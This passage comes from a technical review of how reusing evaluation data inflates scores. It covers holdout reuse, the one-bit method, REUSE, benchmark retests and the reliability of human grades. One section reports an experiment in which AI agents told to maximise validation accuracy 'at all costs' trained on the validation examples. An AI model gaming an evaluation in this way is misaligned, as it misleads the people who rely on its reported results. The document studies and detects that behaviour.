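A developer who gets only one bit per version might do worse work. Bertran and colleagues tested this by having agents built on Claude Opus train models for eight tasks, including predicting income from census data, classifying images, training a language model, and predicting which of two answers people prefer. Each agent could submit models for scoring but couldn't read the validation examples. In one condition it received exact scores, and in the other it received only the single bit. They ran each condition three times.

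On all eight tasks, the agents did as well or slightly better on separate holdout data with one bit than with exact scores. On the five classification tasks, the interval half-widths ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 points, and validation and holdout scores differed by 0 to 1.9 points, always within the intervals. These validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, so a single bit was much more reliable than it would be with 200 grades.

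Another experiment tested how much information is needed to describe a good strategy. One agent searched using exact scores, and a second summarized the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (word fragments). A third then rebuilt the model from only the summary and the training data. For 38 of 41 improvements, the rebuilt model came within 5% of the original or beat it. With an empty summary, the third agent did about as well as the first agent's first attempt, so the summaries contained useful information.

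This works better as an explanation than as a guarantee. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound for a 32-token summary has a half-width of about 20 points even on 5,000 items, because it has to allow for every possible string of 32 tokens. The bound also applies only to the rebuilt model, so the original could still be overfitted.

If a high score comes from memorizing the validation set, a short summary shouldn't reproduce it. To check this, Bertran and colleagues pushed agents to overfit by telling them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs" and letting them read the validation examples. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set, in one case to 200 images, or added wrong labels. The agents soon began training on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 improvements, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result.

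Agents working from 128-token summaries failed to reproduce all 38 of those results. They also failed on 6 of the other 64, so the test detected every case of serious overfitting, with a false positive rate of about 9%. The overfitting here was blatant, and milder cases would be harder to detect. The shop could try something similar by describing its best evaluator in two sentences and asking someone who has never seen the grades to write a new one from that description. If the new evaluator agrees with those grades much less often, much of the original's score probably came from copied examples.

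### REUSE: testing whether each change is an improvement

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* addresses the apparent improvements that the one-bit method accepts but that are due to chance. Its method, REUSE, replaces the current system only when a new candidate passes a statistical test, and the developer or agent learns only whether the system was replaced. The paper calls each replacement a promotion.

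The test ignores items on which the two systems get the same result and counts how many of the remaining items the candidate wins. If the candidate were no better, it would win each remaining item with probability at most one half, so the p-value is the chance of getting at least that many heads when tossing a fair coin once per remaining item.

The candidate passes if the p-value is small enough, and the required level depends on the history. At round t, after p promotions and with c candidates in each round, the error budget for one comparison is:

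δ = α/(t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × H × c^(p+1))

H is the number of ways to place p promotions among the t − 1 earlier rounds. The powers of c account for which candidate won each promotion and which is chosen in the current round. The other factors divide the total risk α so that the budgets for all possible histories add up to no more than α, even if the search never ends. Half of each budget goes to the test and half to a lower limit on the size of the gain.

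With probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the whole run is then a true improvement on the population. The sum of the lower limits is also a guaranteed minimum for the total progress. These guarantees require the evaluation set to consist of independent draws and to influence later candidates only through the promotion decisions.

Checking this way misses small gains, and the gain needed for detection grows as the search continues. Suppose the shop has 200 grades, tests one new prompt at a time, and each new prompt changes whether the evaluator matches the grade on 40 descriptions. The first new prompt must match the grade on 29 of those 40, a net gain of 9 percentage points in agreement. The twentieth, after three promotions, must match on 38 of 40, a net gain of 18 points. If the shop had 1,000 grades and each new prompt still changed the result on a fifth of them, the twentieth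 would need a gain of about 9 points.

Some of this strictness is unavoidable. For a broad class of similar tests, the paper proves that if the required evidence grows too slowly, an agent that sees only the decisions can eventually force a false promotion. The agent collects features that look good on the evaluation set only by chance and combines them into one worthless candidate, much as the shop combined its coin-flipping evaluators.

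The main experiment used Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated the search 30 times. They called a promotion false if it brought no gain on 50,000 separate examples. With 2,000 evaluation examples:

| Method | Promotions | False promotions | Final gain in accuracy |
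|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best scorer each round | 390 | 75 (19.2%) | 7.04 points |
| Build on one of the top four so far | 429 | 89 (20.7%) | 6.72 points |
| Test every candidate at the 5% level | 193 | 4 (2.1%) | 6.45 points |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE made a quarter as many promotions as the simplest method and ended up just as accurate. Each of its promotions brought a true gain of at least 1.2 points. With 10,000 evaluation examples, it could detect gains as small as 0.34 points and again made no false promotions.

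Much of this success depended on a separate development set of 20,000 labeled examples. REUSE screened changes on this set and tested only the promising ones on the evaluation set, which saved its error budget. A variant that used the evaluation set in every round averaged only one promotion per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000. A team with a few hundred grades can't screen changes as thoroughly, so it should expect few promotions.

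*Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) counts histories in a similar way for a coding agent that writes notes for its own later use. The agent keeps new notes only if they raise its success rate by at least 2 points on a fixed panel of 50 tasks. Over about 1,000 tasks per code repository, this check reduced the average drop from peak performance to 1.5 points, compared with 6.1 without it. But the formal guarantee is weak with only 50 tasks. Under the variance the paper assumes for its evaluation tasks, the first set of notes to pass could still lower the true success rate by about 12 points.

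### Comparison with Thresholdout

As with Thresholdout, the developer can read the selection set but never the holdout. The methods differ in what the developer learns about the holdout during the search. These are the holdout grades needed for 20 versions of an evaluator, a tolerance of 10 points and 95% confidence:

| Method | What the developer learns during the search | Holdout grades |
|---|---|---|
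| Thresholdout, one correction, 5-point threshold | Whether each selection score holds up, and one noisy correction | 130,000 |
| Exact scores, counting all histories | Every score | 8,800 |
| A new batch for every version | Every score, and each batch in full after its use | 6,700 |
| The Ladder, with the tighter count | The rounded score of each new best version | 3,300 |
| SparseValidate, ending at the first failure | Whether each selection score holds up | 1,340 |
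| One-bit method, up to four improvements | Whether each version is the new best | 600 |

REUSE doesn't fit in the table because it guarantees that a change is an improvement instead of estimating a score. Under the assumptions of the shop's example, REUSE would need roughly 800 grades to have a reasonable chance of detecting a 10-point gain at the twentieth version.

Thresholdout has an advantage in very large projects because the number of failed checks it can tolerate can grow almost as fast as n², while for SparseValidate that number grows in proportion to n. With the published constants, however, Thresholdout would need fewer grades only after billions of corrections, so counting histories is the better choice for a team improving an evaluator.

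Even 600 hidden grades are more than many teams collect in total. If the shop has 200 grades and hides half of them, the one-bit method's half-width at the fourth improvement is 24 points. A version that matched 90% of the hidden grades could then have a true agreement rate as low as 66%, or about 70% with the sharper interval.

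## How much reuse has inflated scores in practice

The bounds so far allow for bad luck and for developers who exploit the grades as cleverly as possible. To measure how much reuse inflates scores in practice, researchers take candidates chosen on one set of items and score them again on items not used to choose them. In tests on large machine learning benchmarks and on prompt searches with as few as 16 items, they found inflation ranging from almost nothing to 26 points.

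### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that models sort into 1,000 categories. For almost a decade, researchers tuned and compared their models on the same 50,000 test photographs. To check the results, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They also collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with a similar history. For both, they used the original sources and gave labelers the original instructions.

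Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Sampling error could explain only about 1 point of the ImageNet drop, so either years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images or the new images were harder.

The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new images. If tuning to the old images had caused the losses, these models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with 1.1 extra points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

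Recht and colleagues found a better explanation in how people pick the images. At least ten workers judged whether each candidate photograph belonged to its category. When the researchers kept only the photographs that the most workers had accepted, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test set. On the main new set, which included more doubtful photographs, it was 12 points lower than on the original. Changing the selection rule could therefore move accuracy by 14 points. The researchers admit that reuse might still have raised every model's score by about the same amount, which a comparison between models can't detect.

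Kaggle competitions provide a cleaner test. Kaggle randomly splits each competition's test items into a public part, whose scores entrants see as they work, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. Neither part should be harder than the other, since the split is random. Entrants can tune their submissions only to the public part, so the private part serves as a fresh set. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

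They looked most closely at the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy. Public and private scores matched well in nearly all of them. They also looked separately at the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, and found gaps of about 1 point or less in the four competitions with the most submissions. A statistical test found more gaps than chance would produce, especially near the top, but some of these competitions had hundreds of thousands of test items, enough to make a trivial gap statistically significant.

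One of the four, a speech recognition contest, received 24,263 submissions, which were scored on 3,171 public items. Suppose that many submissions guessed at random on a yes-or-no task of the same size. If the answers of every submission that scored below 50% were flipped, a majority vote of all the submissions would score about 99% on the public items. The contest's actual top submissions scored about 1 point higher on the private items than on the public ones.

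A few competitions had much larger gaps. Roelofs and colleagues traced most of these to non-random data splits or very small test sets. One had 90 public items, another had 209, and a third had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. A team with 100 grades is in much the same position as these competitions.

### Why similar candidates cause less inflation

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) give part of the reason ImageNet held up so well. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were either both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If the models had the same accuracies but made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been 62%.

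With 50,000 images, a fixed-list correction already covers 257,397 models at 95% confidence if each score may be off by up to 1 point. Taking the similarity into account raises that number about fourfold, or to about 100 million under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every model and the models' mistakes on the rest are independent. ImageNet models share even more mistakes than this assumption allows, so the true number is probably higher still. Numbers this large are useful because correcting for an adaptive search means counting every candidate it might have reached.

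Automated searches can produce even more similar candidates. When Mania and colleagues ran such a search for good network designs on CIFAR-10, 20 designs picked from it at random matched on 97.5% of images. This similarity meant the test set could cover about ten times as many models.

Even when candidates are similar, the best score can be greatly inflated if the sample is very small. Suppose 66 equally good candidates differ on 15% of items, as the ImageNet models do on average. By the earlier formula for the winner's curse, the best score would be about 0.3 points too high on 50,000 items and about 16 points too high on 16 items.

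### Prompt searches with 16 to 256 items

Hu and Tang measured inflation directly in searches of this smaller size. In each round, the best of four rewritten instructions replaced the current one if it scored higher on a selection set. After 20 rounds on the same items, Hu and Tang scored the final instruction on 600 held-out items.

Their three tasks were classifying questions by the type of answer they call for (TREC), classifying bank customers' messages by what they are about (Banking77), and solving school math problems (GSM8K). Improving a prompt for TREC or Banking77 is statistically much like improving an evaluator's prompt, with the correct labels in place of human grades.

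For the main study, Hu and Tang wrote down five predictions in a dated plan before the first run. They tested each of four combinations of model and task with eight random seeds. These were the results:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A search with 256 items improves the instruction more than one with 16 | True on TREC, by 10.5 and 6.4 points for two models, but not clearly on GSM8K |
| A search with 256 items has less inflation than one with 16 | True in three of four settings, by about 15 points. In the fourth, on Banking77, the reduction was 10.5 points and narrowly missed statistical significance |
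| With 16 items, the search makes the Banking77 instruction worse | Not confirmed. Accuracy changed by −0.6 points, which could be chance |
| A stricter rule, based on earlier pilot runs, beats keeping the best scorer | Not confirmed. The rule ended 2.1 points lower |
| Choosing on half of the items and confirming on the other half beats keeping the best scorer | Not confirmed. The rule ended 1.6 points lower |

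The final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points above its held-out accuracy with 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above with 256. On Banking77, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy stayed about the same. The stricter rules for accepting a new version didn't produce better instructions. REUSE, which also requires proof of improvement, did about as well as the simplest method in its own experiment, but that experiment used 2,000 evaluation examples.

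Hu and Tang departed from their plan in some ways. They wrote the analysis script ten minutes after the first run started, when 16 of the 336 runs had finished, and later changed it only to fix an error in how it saved its output. They also found 12 TREC questions in both the held-out set and the pool from which they drew the other items. The main conclusions held when they removed these questions.

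With 16 items, much of the inflation appeared in the first round, when the measured gains of newly adopted versions were too high by an average of 9.1 points. After 11 to 20 rounds, inflation had reached 13.6 points, not counting the starting instruction's own error. With 64 items, inflation was 3.2 points in the first round and 7.2 points after 11 to 20 rounds. A team with very few grades can therefore get a badly inflated score from a single choice.

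The starting point also matters. A one-sentence instruction leaves plenty of room for real improvement, but many teams begin with a prompt that already works. Hu and Tang tested this with a newer model and with GEPA, a popular prompt optimizer. GEPA has a language model read failed examples and revise the prompt, and it returns the version with the best score on a validation set that it reuses throughout. These are the gains in points when each search started from a good prompt:

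| Search and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple search, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Simple search, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The figures for the simple search come from only four seeds per task. Hu and Tang ran four more per task after seeing those results, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory. Over all eight seeds, the simple search overstated its gains by 16.3 points on TREC and 11.5 on Banking77 with 16 items, and by about 1.5 points on each task with 256 items.

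GEPA's largest overstatement came in a longer search that started from a one-sentence prompt. It overstated its gain on TREC by 26.5 points with 16 validation items and understated it by 1.9 points with 256. The true gains were nearly the same, at 18.5 and 19.0 points. Checking a prompt on 16 items takes fewer evaluations, so within the same budget GEPA built a pool of 91 prompts with the small set and only 9 with the large one. The extra search seems to have made up for the noisier scores, so the main harm from the small validation set was an inflated estimate of the gain. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, which avoids this problem.

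MIPROv2, another optimizer, writes its instructions first and then searches among them. With 16 items, its validation scores overstated the gain by 5.5 points on TREC and 6.6 on Banking77. The Banking77 scores implied a gain of 5 points, but the prompts it returned were 1.6 points worse than the original. With 256 items, the overstatement on Banking77 was 2.4 points, although with five seeds the difference could easily be chance.

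Hu and Tang also tested a simple remedy. They scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the search had never used for selection. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the gain's typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, and halving it would take about 256 items.

In those experiments this check added little work, because the tasks came with correct answers. It needed 128 extra model calls, a tenth of what the search used. A team choosing an evaluator needs human grades for the check instead. If it selected on 16 grades, a check on 64 more would multiply its grading work by five.

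### Evaluators tuned on human labels

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) needed an evaluator to rate how faithfully a text reported the facts in its input, on a scale from 1 to 5. They labeled 540 texts themselves and repeatedly revised the prompt for DeepSeek V4 Pro to bring its ratings closer to their labels. They then ran the final prompt with DeepSeek and four other models on both the 540 texts and 108 held-out texts.

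They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalizes a near miss less than a large error:

| Evaluator | 540 tuning labels | 108 held-out labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 |

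The researchers see DeepSeek's drop as a sign of overfitting. This kind of kappa behaves much like a correlation, so its standard error is roughly (1 − κ²)/√n. That is 0.03 for the tuning labels, 0.08 for the held-out labels, and 0.09 for the difference between the two kappas. The drop of 0.205 is about 2.3 standard errors, and sampling error alone would produce one that large about 2% of the time. The approximation is rough because it assumes normally distributed ratings.

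DeepSeek's exact agreement is weaker evidence, because its fall from 54.8% to 48.1% is only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. The other evaluators used the same prompt on the same texts, and their kappas changed by no more than 0.05, so the held-out texts weren't harder in general. Overfitting to DeepSeek's particular mistakes is the most likely explanation, but the data are consistent with a true drop in kappa of about 0.03 to 0.38.

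The researchers chose Kimi after seeing the held-out results, so those 108 labels were no longer a fresh test of it. This probably did little harm, since Kimi had only the fourth-best kappa on the held-out labels and the researchers picked it partly because the top scorer, Claude, cost too much. The small sample is a bigger concern. Kimi matched 71.3% of the held-out labels exactly, but the fixed-list half-width for five candidates and 108 labels is 16 points.

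The study's main result depended on the choice of evaluator. Kimi rated texts with false input facts 0.049 points lower than texts with true ones, while DeepSeek rated them 0.177 points lower. The researchers would have reported an effect more than three times as large if they had used DeepSeek.

Reuse did much less harm in *Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a study of compressed language models for finance. The study compared two evaluators, DeepSeek and Claude, that marked answers as correct or incorrect. Their verdicts differed on 252 of 3,000 answers. One researcher labeled all 252, plus 252 of the answers on which the evaluators agreed, without seeing either verdict. With the two groups weighted by how common they were, DeepSeek matched the human labels on 91.4% of answers and Claude on 90.0%. The researchers used the same labels to choose DeepSeek and to report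 its 91.4% agreement.

Choosing the better of only two candidates adds very little bias when they disagree so rarely. Even if the two were equally good, the winner's score would be only about 0.2 points too high on average. The sampling error from labeling only some of the answers on which they agreed is about 1.3 points, so a separate holdout would have gained the researchers almost nothing. They learned more by scoring every model again with Claude, which raised the scores by 4 to 15 points but didn't change the conclusions. Two evaluators that agree with human grades at nearly the same rate can therefore still give very different absolute scores.

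In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each evaluator on 9,615 rated chatbot replies, using different starting values, and reported whichever version did better on 1,941 test replies. This is selection on the test set, but choosing between two equally good versions on that many replies inflates agreement by less than 1 point.

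Other teams have far fewer labels. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026), five experts graded a chemistry assistant's answers to 30 questions on four qualities. The researchers used these grades to compare four models and kept Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then added 20 of the graded answers to its prompt as examples and tested it on the other 10, where its alignment with the experts rose from 0.80 to 0.86.

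The 10 questions have four scores each, so this gain is equivalent to five of the 40 scores moving one step closer to the experts' scores on a three-step scale. The same questions had already been used to help choose Gemini, which could have inflated the starting figure of 0.80 but doesn't explain the gain. With so few questions, the gain could still be luck.

*AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator at Meta that predicts whether engineers will accept or abandon a code change written by an AI agent, so its labels are outcomes of ordinary work instead of grades. The researchers revised its prompt on 125 changes, chose the best version on 27 others, and tested that version on 17 they had never used. It predicted 13 of the 17 outcomes correctly, compared with 10 for the old evaluator. The 95% interval for the improvement in chance-corrected agreement ran from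 0.00 to 0.74. Adding the 27 changes used for selection to the test set made the improvement slightly smaller, so there was no sign of inflation, but 17 changes are too few to rule it out.

On 16 changes from an older version of the agent, the new evaluator got 8 right and the old one got 12. The researchers attributed this to changes in the agent's work. A fresh test set doesn't protect against such a change in the population.

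Some tools select an evaluator on tiny batches of human grades but don't report the winning score. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) repeatedly revise an evaluator as human ratings of chatbot replies arrive. One of their methods compares 13 versions of the scoring instructions at each revision, using at most 20 rated replies at the second revision. If the 13 were equally good pass-or-fail evaluators that differed on 20% of replies, the best score would be about 12 points too high. But the evaluator's running error record doesn't have this bias, because the evaluator rates each new reply before the optimizer can learn from its human rating.

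### Why the results differ so much

Most of the difference comes from the number of items. Chance errors shrink with the square root of that number, so going from 16 items to 256 should cut inflation to a quarter. The 13 to 20 points that Hu and Tang found with 16 items would become 3 to 5 points, and they measured 1 to 5. With 50,000 items, the same rule predicts 0.2 to 0.4 points, far too little to show up in the ImageNet retest. For a team running a search of similar length, it predicts 5 to 8 points with 100 grades and 4 to 6 with 200.

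Inflation also depends on how much the candidates differ and how many are real improvements. Between 2012 and 2018, ImageNet accuracy rose from about 57% to 83%, so the real differences between old and new models were much larger than the noise. In Hu and Tang's searches, only 4 to 39% of new versions after the first round were better than the instruction they would replace. When real improvements are that rare, many apparent improvements are due to luck. A team that already has a good evaluator should therefore be especially suspicious of a large gain on a small set of grades.

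The last difference is how much the developer can see. Kaggle entrants see their scores but not the test labels. In Hu and Tang's main study, the model that wrote new instructions received failed examples only from a separate pool, so all the inflation came from using scores to decide which versions to keep. Many teams read the cases where the evaluator disagrees with the same human grades they use for scoring, and some copy those cases into the prompt. Bertran, Roth and Wu found with their research agents that even large validation sets offer little protection against this. For such a team, an estimate of 5 to 8 points of inflation on 100 grades could be too low.

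## Whether one person's grades meet the conditions of the guarantees

Thresholdout, SparseValidate and the one-bit method limit overfitting to a holdout only if the holdout consists of independent draws from a population and the developer learns about it only through the software's answers. It isn't obvious that one employee's opinions of product descriptions can meet those conditions. People sometimes revise their grades, which causes separate problems, so we assume for now that the grades don't change.

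### A population of opinions

One could object that the theorems don't apply to subjective grades because there is no true answer to estimate. Shankar and colleagues similarly ask whether people who build evaluators should assume that "ground truth" labels exist.

The theorems don't require a true answer, though. The shop's population consists of descriptions paired with the employee's grades, and those grades can be partly random. Suppose the employee dislikes exaggeration, tolerates clichés, and fails about half of the descriptions with exclamation marks, depending on mood. If these habits are stable, each graded description is drawn from the same distribution. The guarantee then covers how often an evaluator would match the employee's grades on new descriptions.

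The guarantee doesn't cover correctness. If the employee wrongly believes that a kettle is dishwasher-safe, an evaluator that makes the same mistake gets credit for it. The guarantee also doesn't cover other people's opinions. Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use EvalGen on a prompt that extracts well-known names from tweets, and all nine had a criterion about hashtags. One didn't want the model to extract Nike from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted Nike without the hashtag symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which looked for the symbol, and it matched only the second person's grades.

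Summary results can hide such differences. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, with each comparison labeled by both crowdworkers and experts. The two groups often disagreed about individual comparisons but ranked the six models identically. On a leaderboard of ten models, the same amount of disagreement would change the ranking with probability 0.86. So even if two graders rank a few models the same way, a team can't assume that an evaluator chosen with one grader's grades also suits the other.

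Grades can also depend on one another. One of the nine practitioners twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, to be consistent with earlier grades. An early decision about hashtags can determine a dozen later grades in this way. If the grader always keeps to that decision, it is one of the habits that the guarantee covers. But if the grader could easily decide the other way next month, those dozen grades provide little more information about hashtags than one would.

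### How inconsistency limits agreement

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, where only one answer in each pair used personal facts about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when the first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight.

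No evaluator can fully match a grader who is this inconsistent. Suppose the shop's employee has a usual verdict on each description and gives it with probability q. If the employee grades a description twice, without remembering the first grade, the chance of two matching grades is:

Repeat agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

The best possible evaluator always gives the person's usual verdict, so it matches any one grade with probability q. If q is 0.9 for every description, two grades the person gives the same description agree 82% of the time, and an evaluator can match at most 90% of the person's grades on average.

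The ceiling is lower if the inconsistency is concentrated in a few descriptions. Suppose the employee always gives the same grade to 64% of descriptions and tosses a mental coin for the rest. Repeat agreement is again 82%, but now the best evaluator also matches only 82% of grades, because nothing can predict the coin tosses. In general, if repeat agreement is r, the ceiling lies between r and (1 + √(2r − 1))/2:

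| Repeat agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 68% | 80% |
| 74% | 74% | 85% |
| 82% | 82% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

The shop can use this to check a reported score. If the employee's repeat agreement is 82% and an evaluator matches 15 of 16 grades, or 94%, some of the evaluator's score must come from luck, selection or copied examples. The repeat agreement is itself an estimate, with a standard error of about 5 points for 75 comparisons.

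A model can agree with a person more often than two people agree with each other, though researchers sometimes treat the rate between people as the ceiling. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper calls this a "practical upper bound" for a model trained on their labels, and its model reached 65.68%. The formula above puts the ceiling for matching one randomly chosen expert between 71% and 83%, so the model may have had much more room to improve than the paper's bound suggests.

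*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares agreement among people with agreement between language models and people across 14 earlier studies. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the seven studies where people agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but one of the models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against people. In the other seven, the average among people was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. These models agreed with people better there than people agreed with each other, as one would expect if people's grades are noisy. A low score for an evaluator can therefore reflect a task on which people disagree.

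The shop can raise the ceiling by having the employee grade each description three times and taking the majority verdict. If q is 0.8, the majority verdict matches the employee's usual verdict about 90% of the time, so the ceiling rises from 80% to about 90%. This takes three times as much grading, and the shop then measures agreement with the majority verdict instead of with a single grade.

Making the evaluator more consistent doesn't raise the ceiling on its agreement with the human grades. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged the same 50 research papers twice, and Claude's two rounds matched each other more closely than the people's did. But the paper warns that a model can repeat the same bias every time.

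All of this assumes that the employee's two grades differ only by chance. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated some images again after six months, and the weighted kappa between the rounds was 0.54. After looking at the changed ratings, the researchers concluded that the annotator had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people, not that the images were ambiguous. That changes the population, so the guarantee for an evaluator tested on the first round wouldn't extend to the second, however many grades the first contained.

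Graders vary a good deal in how consistent they are. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged some pairs of answers a second time, after a substantial delay and with the answers in reverse order, and their judgments were highly stable. A team should therefore measure its own grader's consistency instead of using a figure from another study.

### Outputs with more than one defensible verdict

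A grader may also find either verdict on an output reasonable. Suppose 20 of the shop's 100 graded descriptions are borderline. The employee would accept either verdict on them but has to choose, and fails all 20. Evaluator A gives the right verdict on all 80 clear descriptions and passes the borderline ones. Evaluator B fails the borderline ones, as the employee did, but gets 10 of the clear ones wrong. B agrees with 90 grades and A with 80, so the shop keeps B, although the employee would have accepted all of A's verdicts.

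The statistical guarantee still holds here. Both scores may accurately estimate agreement with the employee's forced choices, but that agreement isn't what the shop needed to measure.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied this problem with eight language models and 11 rating tasks. They asked each model for a single rating and, separately, for every rating that could reasonably apply. The models differed widely in how they resolved borderline cases. On a task about the fluency of summaries, when a model gave the negative option as its single rating, the estimated chance that it would also include the positive option among the reasonable ones ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

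These differences affected which evaluator looked best. On the same task, GPT-3.5 Turbo did best on one common measure of agreement, but its estimate of how many summaries were fluent was off by 28 percentage points more than the estimate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best evaluator for that purpose. The study had no data on which other ratings its human raters would have accepted, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions. The 28-point difference assumes that raters would have accepted only the rating they gave.

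Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option and telling graders exactly when to use it. If that isn't possible, graders can mark every verdict they would accept. A team that already has forced choices can collect both kinds of rating on a small subset. In their experiments, 100 outputs were enough to choose evaluators almost as well as with complete information. For teams with only forced choices, they suggest comparing the distribution of human ratings on each output with the evaluator's. That needs several ratings per output, which a person who grades everything once can't provide.

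### How EvalGen picks outputs to grade

Even a perfectly consistent grader produces misleading scores if the graded outputs aren't a random sample. EvalGen picks them using its candidates' verdicts. It first estimates how often each candidate passes an output. A candidate that fails almost everything reveals little about any one output, so EvalGen gives more weight to a failure from a candidate that passes most of them. It combines the failures into a score for how likely each output is to be bad, and shows the user the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring outputs in turn. (The formula in the paper adds up passes instead of failures, which contradicts the explanation beside it.)

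Shankar and colleagues compared this alternating rule with picking outputs at random, always picking the highest-scoring output, and always picking the lowest-scoring one. On both the medical and the product task, they ran each rule ten times with 16 grades and the same candidates, then measured the winning evaluators' alignment on every labeled output. Results varied widely with random picking. The other three rules did better, and each gave the same result in all ten trials. The alternating rule wasn't consistently the best of the three.

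The identical results are less reassuring than they look. Those three rules involve no chance, so the ten trials on each task were one trial repeated, and each rule has only two results. The experiment also measured how good the winning evaluators were, not how accurate a report card based on the 16 grades would be. A sample that is useful for choosing an evaluator can still give a poor estimate of its agreement.

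EvalGen's medical results show how large the distortion can be. The chosen evaluators failed about 15 of the 84 outputs, 9 of them bad and 6 good. They passed the other 69, including 18 bad ones. Suppose a user had graded eight random outputs from each group, which is a simplified version of alternating:

| | All 84 outputs | Eight from each group, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 71% | 67% |
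| Coverage | 33% | 70% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 35% |
| Alignment score | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Half of this sample comes from the outputs the evaluators marked as failing, which make up less than a fifth of the total. The sample therefore contains too few of the bad outputs the evaluators missed, and coverage appears to be twice what it is. Grading more outputs in the same proportions would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

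Agreement changes little in this example, but estimates of it can also be badly wrong. EvalGen's actual rule picks the outputs with the most extreme scores, which may be the easiest to judge. If an evaluator matches 95% of grades on the extreme outputs and 70% on the three-fifths in between, its agreement across all outputs is 80%, but a sample of only the extreme outputs would put it at 95%.

A user's choice of when to stop grading can also bias the result. Two of the nine practitioners wanted to go back and grade more because they hadn't reached the alignment numbers they hoped for. Suppose an evaluator's true agreement is 75%, and the user stops after ten grades if the evaluator has matched at least eight, but otherwise grades ten more. The reported agreement will average about 78%, even if the outputs are a random sample.

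### Weighting the grades

A team can correct an uneven sample by weighting each graded output by the inverse of its chance of being sampled, provided that chance was known and above zero for every output. In the medical example, the user graded 8 of the 15 failed outputs and 8 of the 69 passed ones. Each of the eight failed outputs therefore stands for 1.9 outputs, and each of the eight passed ones for 8.6. On average, the weighted sample represents 9 bad outputs caught and 18 missed, which brings coverage back to 33%.

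Weighting usually costs some precision. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a version of Hoeffding's inequality for random samples from separate groups. If group j makes up a share wⱼ of all outputs and contains nⱼ of the grades, the half-width is:

t = √(ln(2/δ) × (w₁²/n₁ + w₂²/n₂ + …)/2)

For the 16 medical grades, this gives 40 points at 95% confidence, compared with 34 for an ordinary random sample of 16.

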